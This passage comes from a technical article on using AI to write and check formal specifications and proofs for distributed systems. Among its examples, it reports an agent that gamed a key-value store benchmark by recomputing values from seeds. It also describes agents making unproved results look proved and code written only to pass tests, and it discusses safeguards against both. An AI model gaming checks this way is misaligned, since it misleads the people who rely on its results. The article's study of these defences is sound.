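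A real store couldn't keep every request number forever. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, and having AI write a fast version and prove that the two agree. Here, the fast version could remember only the highest request number from each client. The two versions agree only if request numbers always rise and each client waits for an answer before sending its next request. The AI could not complete the proof without stating these assumptions, whereas tests might never reveal that the code depends on them.

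The interpreter in Anthropic's October work is a larger example. According to OpenNET, AI wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but it shows only that the interpreter follows the description. To check whether the interpreter behaved like real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and all the differences were known edge cases.

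De Moura, who created Z3, the solver behind many verification tools, prefers Lean to tools such as Verus and Dafny, which send each claim to a solver. He argues that a solver gives an agent only a pass or fail result, and that a proof can stop working when the solver changes. The first complaint is somewhat overstated, because Verus does identify the claim that failed. A solver is also convenient for a function as small as `Execute`, since the agent has no proof to write. Lean's advantage is greater for long proofs, where an agent can see after each step what it still has to prove.

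### From one process to several servers

The Dafny proof remains valid even if the team uses the faulty design. In that design, each server runs the same `Execute`, but a new leader starts with a counter of 1 and an empty list. The `requires` line is then false, so the lemma does not apply. No proof about `Execute` alone can reveal this mistake, because it is in what one server passes to the next.

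The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem have the same limit on a much larger scale. Each describes one program that receives one input and exits. A server in a replicated store is meant to keep running, and its input is a stream of messages whose order depends on the network and the other servers. Checking whether two servers disagree about the counter also requires looking at the state of both. A proof about the store has to describe all the servers together and the ways messages and machines can fail.

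Threads cause a similar problem inside each server, because one thread can change data between two of another thread's instructions. HashiCorp's Raft library broke because a heartbeat thread changed the term while the main thread was using it. OpenNET notes that the October proofs do not cover errors caused by multithreading.

The known solution is to prove the protocol correct and then prove that each server's code follows it. IronFleet's programmers did both by hand. AI can now help with both proofs. De Moura describes Veil, a tool built on Lean that searches for counterexamples to a protocol and can prove it correct for any number of servers. While proving a consensus protocol called Rabia, Veil's developers found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification. For simpler protocols, Claude Code can work out most of the necessary invariants within minutes.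 But Veil checks only the protocol, so someone still has to show that the code follows it.

AlphaProof Code makes that connection for libsignal. Signal's protocol runs between devices over a network that an attacker may control, so its guarantees cover who can read a message and who sent it, not only what a single program does with a single input. A replicated store needs other guarantees, such as that committed data survives a crash and that servers agree on its order. The same approach may also be possible for those, but it would need the kind of protocol proof that the language models failed to produce for most of etcd's and ZooKeeper's properties.

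De Moura expects verified components to fit together safely as long as each has a proof against a shared specification. For the counter, that specification would have to state that a new leader inherits the list of requests as well as the total. An engineer who knew to write that down would probably have avoided the bug anyway. TLC would find the bug for an engineer who hadn't thought of it, which is a good reason to check the design first even when the team plans to prove the code.

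### Do agents write better code with a specification?

To test whether a formal specification helps an agent write code with fewer errors, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks and budget, provide a specification in half of the attempts, and count the errors with a test that the agent never sees. The comparisons described so far don't test this, because they concern bugs in existing code.

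The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's test of four methods. The two most successful were an ordinary review and an attempted proof in ordinary language, neither of which required a formal specification or a proof checker. This suggests that a team that only wants to find bugs should start with a review. Category Labs had a different result when its engineers used AI to verify C++ code in the software that runs the Monad blockchain. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that language models often missed bugs when asked to review the code but found them when asked to prove it correct in Rocq. This is one company's experience without a control group. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because trying to explain why a program is correct may help a language model whether or not anything checks the explanation.

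For distributed and concurrent systems, the closest evidence is the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, in which Claude Code found far more bugs as part of Specula than on its own. But that comparison also concerned existing code. A specification could help more when an agent writes a new replicated store, because the agent would learn about a lost request number before building on the mistake, or it could help less if language models already know the standard designs well enough to avoid such mistakes.

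## Who checks the specification?

Model checkers and proof checkers compare a design or a program with its specification. They cannot determine whether the specification requires the right behavior, so a bad specification can pass every check.

This can happen when the property is vacuous, meaning it holds whatever the system does. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of language models that translate mathematics into Lean. The original text contained a deliberate mistake, the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The Lean version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the models specially trained for translation made silent changes like this, and those best at translating correct statements made the most.

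A property can also omit a requirement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database whose only requirement is to "put and get values". A database that keeps everything in memory meets this requirement but loses all its data when the machine restarts.

Sometimes the model leaves out the fault that matters. The faulty counter design failed when a new leader had no record of which requests the old one had executed. If the engineer's model has no action for changing the leader, `AtMostOnce` holds in the model and TLC reports no error.

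A verified system can still fail if it breaks an assumption of the proof. For example, a proof that a database survives crashes may assume that data is in permanent storage once the disk confirms the write. If the disk confirms too early, a power cut can destroy the data even though the proof is valid.

Krentsel and colleagues use "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and "model gap" for the difference between the conditions they assumed and the real ones. A proof cannot close either gap, because it takes the written requirements and the assumed conditions as given.

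### The database that stopped storing data

Both gaps contributed to a failure described in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' agents design, write and test a key-value store for a particular workload. In one run, the agents made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then the store suddenly became about six times faster. It passed all the correctness tests.

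The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed. The agent noticed this and built a store that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. The tests passed because the returned bytes matched the bytes last written. A reviewer reading the code was surprised to find a random-number generator in the part that reads data.

Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its clients send, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of it. But a proof could have helped if the property had been that every read returns the last value written, whatever that value is. The agent could not have proved this, because 16 bytes cannot encode every longer value. Liu and colleagues responded by putting hidden random data in the values and testing restarts and memory shortages. They also added an auditor agent that regularly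 looks for such shortcuts and writes tests against them.

A proof doesn't always exclude this kind of shortcut. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, an AI-built and formally verified database engine that its creators reported to be 22 to 61 times faster than two established ones. Most of the gain came from data structures that the agents had prepared for each benchmark query. Without these structures, the engine was still about three times faster, but its code used details of how the benchmark's data is generated. For example, it looked for customer k in row k − 1. The code checks whether the data follows the pattern, so the shortcut is compatible with a proof that the answers are right, but the proof doesn't guarantee the same speed on other data.

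### What TLA+ cannot express

Engineers sometimes know exactly what they want but can't state it in TLA+. Wayne explains that a TLA+ property has to be true of each behaviour on its own, which excludes several useful kinds of statement. Others can't be expressed because TLA+ formulas refer directly only to one state, one step or the whole future.

| Kind of statement | Example | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
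| Something is possible | Plan 3 can go live | Claim that it never happens and let TLC refute the claim |
| A comparison of behaviours | The same actions never use more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode | Put two copies of the system in one model |
| A statistic | 95% of requests get an answer within 5 ms | Export the states and steps, and analyse them with other software |
| Real time | Every request gets an answer within 5 ms | Add a variable that acts as a clock |
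| The result of several steps | Delete followed by undo restores the text | Add a variable that records earlier states |

Engineers commonly check that something is possible by asserting that it never happens and letting the TLC model checker find a violation. Computer Things' *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023) points out the limits of this workaround. TLC stops at the first violation, so checking whether two things are possible takes two runs. Checking that something is possible from every starting state is much harder.

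Statements that compare behaviours are called hyperproperties, and they include many security requirements. To refute the example about power, one needs two behaviours with the same actions, one in each mode. A combined model runs both copies side by side and gives them the same actions, so the comparison becomes an ordinary invariant:

`powerSaving <= powerNormal`

The price is a larger search. If one copy has 10,000 states, the pair can have up to 100 million.

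A clock variable advances only by the ticks specified in the model, so someone still has to find out how long each step takes in the real system.

### Do language models write shallow properties?

In March 2026, Wayne argued in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* that language models mostly write "obvious" properties, which fail only if somebody has forgotten a condition or failed to update a variable. In one AI-written specification, an action marks an attack as detected and sets the decision to "block". The property, that the decision is "block" whenever an attack is marked as detected, does little more than repeat the action. The same project's Alloy specification did not compile, so nobody can have run it.

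Wayne sees this problem in almost every specification written by AI, and 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". The AI-written specifications lack "subtle" properties, which fail because of timing or events several steps apart. Wayne and a client explicitly asked Claude for a good liveness or action property and did not get one.

Wayne also gives a counterexample. Cheng Huang, who reported the race condition in Azure Storage, later had AI write a specification with a much subtler property, that a strict read never returns a version older than one already committed. But Huang was probably already an expert, and the system had a complete specification in P.

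Wayne wondered whether the article would be obsolete by June, and parts of it now are. Specula's agents inferred invariants from code, comments and old bug reports, and developers confirmed many of the bugs it then found. In Antithesis's work on Raft, AI wrote properties about committed entries that depend on events many steps apart. Both projects had more to rely on than a beginner with a short prompt would. Specula follows a strict procedure that requires evidence for each invariant. Two experts reviewed Antithesis's properties, and Raft's main guarantees are already well known.

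The inductive invariants that Cheng and colleagues' agents found are also deep, but a person had already supplied the property to be proved. The agent looked for a stronger statement that would help prove it. An agent can do this very well without any information about whether anyone needs the property.

This supports Tolmach and Klaus's view that the hard part is now specification rather than proof. Before proving anything about a queue that several threads share, for example, someone has to decide whether items must come out in order, whether memory can run out and which operations are indivisible, because these choices determine what theorem is proved. They also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original text.

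Better inference will reduce this work, but an agent can recover only the intentions that people have left traces of. Liu and colleagues asked for a database with an 8 GB memory budget. The first working version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the test. They had assumed that anyone would leave some memory free, but the next version did so only after they added that requirement to the specification. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues more generally that whether a specification fits its purpose depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't easily settle it.

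### Safeguards for AI-written proofs

Even with the right property, the proof has to be genuine, and agents have sometimes made unproved results look proved. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if it meets three conditions:

1. *The target is fixed.* The agent can read the model and the theorem but cannot change them. It may add definitions and lemmas, but no assumptions, because a false assumption would make any theorem provable.
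2. *Every lemma has a proof.* TLAPS can accept the last step of a proof even if a lemma that it cites has no valid proof. A program therefore traces which lemmas the theorem uses, which lemmas those use, and so on. If any of them lacks a proof, the theorem doesn't count.
3. *Grading takes place in a clean environment.* The system copies only the finished proof into a fresh container, which has the original files and unmodified tools, and checks it again there.

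The agents are allowed to run the same checker that grades them while they work. This is safe because a proof has to cover every case. An agent that sees its tests, however, can write code just to pass them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes withholding the verification material from the agent that builds the software.

The model checkers can also be wrong. FuzzTLA, a project supported by the TLA+ Foundation, generates random specifications, runs TLC and Apalache on them and compares the verdicts. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) reports that people were still finding nontrivial bugs in both tools in early 2026. The same method can test the new model checkers that people are now writing with AI.

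These safeguards protect the theorem as written, including any mistake in it. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion and its Lean version. At one point the Lean version needed a stronger assumption than the written argument, so it proved a weaker result.

### Ways to test a specification

Engineers can look for such mistakes by testing the specification itself:

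| Method | What the engineer does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Breaks the model on purpose and expects a violation | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Reachability checks | Claims that a normal event never happens and expects TLC to refute it | Properties that are too weak |
| Known bugs | Models a design that has already failed and expects the same failure | New kinds of failure |
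| Second specification | Has someone else write one independently and compares the two | Requirements missing from the material both authors used |
| Human review | Asks people who know the system whether the properties fit its purpose | Small mistakes in formulas |

Spencer and colleagues checked for empty invariants using a method related to planting errors, but it changes the invariant instead of the model. It caught one specification, generated by an alternative version of their language model, that had passed TLC with an invariant that was always true.

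To find out whether the properties would catch a mistake in the design, the engineer has to break the model. The DNS model with its first repair is a good subject, because an Enactor there compares plans at the moment of writing. Suppose there are two Enactors and three plans, all actions are weakly fair, and the engineer has written four properties:

- *Range:* `live \in 1..MaxPlan`
- *Never empty:* `live \notin deleted`
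- *No going back:* `[][live' >= live]_live`
- *Progress:* `<>(live = 3)`

All four hold in the repaired model. The engineer now plants one error at a time:

| Planted error | Range | Never empty | No going back | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Apply` uses its original line, without the new comparison | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| The clean-up also deletes the plan its Enactor has just handled | misses | catches | misses | misses |
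| `Apply` uses its original line, but the clean-up spares the live plan | misses | misses | catches | misses |
| `Check` requires `latest < live` instead of `latest > live` | misses | misses | misses | catches |

The range invariant catches no errors, but each of the other properties catches an error that all the rest miss.

The last planted error stops the Enactors from ever picking up a plan. The record stays at plan 1, nobody deletes anything, and every safety property holds. TLC's deadlock check would normally give a warning, but an engineer has to switch it off for this model. A reachability check finds the error without fairness conditions. The engineer has TLC check the deliberately false claim that plan 3 never goes live. In the working model, TLC finds a four-step counterexample: two publications, a check and an application. In the broken model it finds none, which reveals that plan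 3 can never go live.

An undetected change doesn't always mean that a property is weak. If the engineer removes `latest > live` from `Check`, all four properties still hold, because the only new thing an Enactor can do is repeat work on the plan that is already live. The third planted error isn't clearly a fault either, since Amazon's team accepted that an older plan might briefly return.

Known bugs are especially useful for testing what a model leaves out. Demirbas could tell that ChatGPT's first translation of the DNS race was wrong because the race had actually happened. For a new design, an engineer can instead remove a safeguard known to be necessary, such as Raft's rule about entries from the leader's current term, and see whether TLC finds the resulting data loss.

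A second specification is most useful if its author has not seen the first. *Review SysMoBench* notes that the benchmark's specification-writing agents are told not to write invariants, so an agent can't choose invariants that its own model happens to satisfy. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that more reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete material.

Human review can supply what the material lacks, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* makes a person's approval of the requirements part of its framework. Reviewers need more than the formulas, because even researchers who know temporal logic sometimes misread them. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the general rule. A reviewer who sees the record go back from plan 3 to plan 2 may object at once, without having thought to forbid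 it beforehand. Language models can help with the review but can't replace it yet. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults.

### Do engineers lose the understanding?

If a language model writes the specification, the engineers may never face the questions they would have had to settle to write it themselves. Reading it is a poor substitute, since a reader has to work out why it includes some details and not others. When Helwer wrote specifications for clients, Helwer gained most of the understanding, and perhaps nobody would gain it if a language model wrote them instead.

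In one of Wayne's 2025 trials, described in Computer Things, the AI rewrote a specification for one process to cover several. It did the tedious work of converting all the variables and their uses, but did not account for the new race conditions. Someone doing this by hand would have had more occasions to ask what another process might do between two steps.

The opposing argument is that most engineers have never written a specification, so they have little of this understanding to lose. With language models, they no longer have to write the notation that put many of them off. They still have to describe each property precisely, and that involves much of the thinking. Lorica (2026) draws on a conversation with de Moura in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* and expects engineers to spend more time deciding what software should do and checking whether specifications express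 it.

Engineers can also learn from a model by trying it out. *Interactive TLA plus* observes that programmers understand code by running it on different inputs, while TLA+ demands more reasoning. It proposes more interactive and visual tools. *Intro to TLA plus for the LLM era* draws a small model as a graph, with a node for each state and a labelled edge for each step. A reader can follow a behaviour as a path through the graph, though this works only for small models.

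No study appears to have measured how much engineers understand after using an AI-written specification. Wayne isn't sure how much AI reduces the practice someone needs. It might cut it from 80 hours to 20, or only to 75.

The loss probably matters less when a team is looking for bugs in existing code, because a test that reproduces a bug is useful even to a developer who has never read the model. It matters more for a new design, where somebody has to decide which failures to tolerate and what the system must guarantee. An engineer can keep those decisions by writing the properties and the list of possible faults, and leaving the actions to the language model. The properties and the actions then have different authors, so a misunderstanding in either is more likely to show up as a violation.
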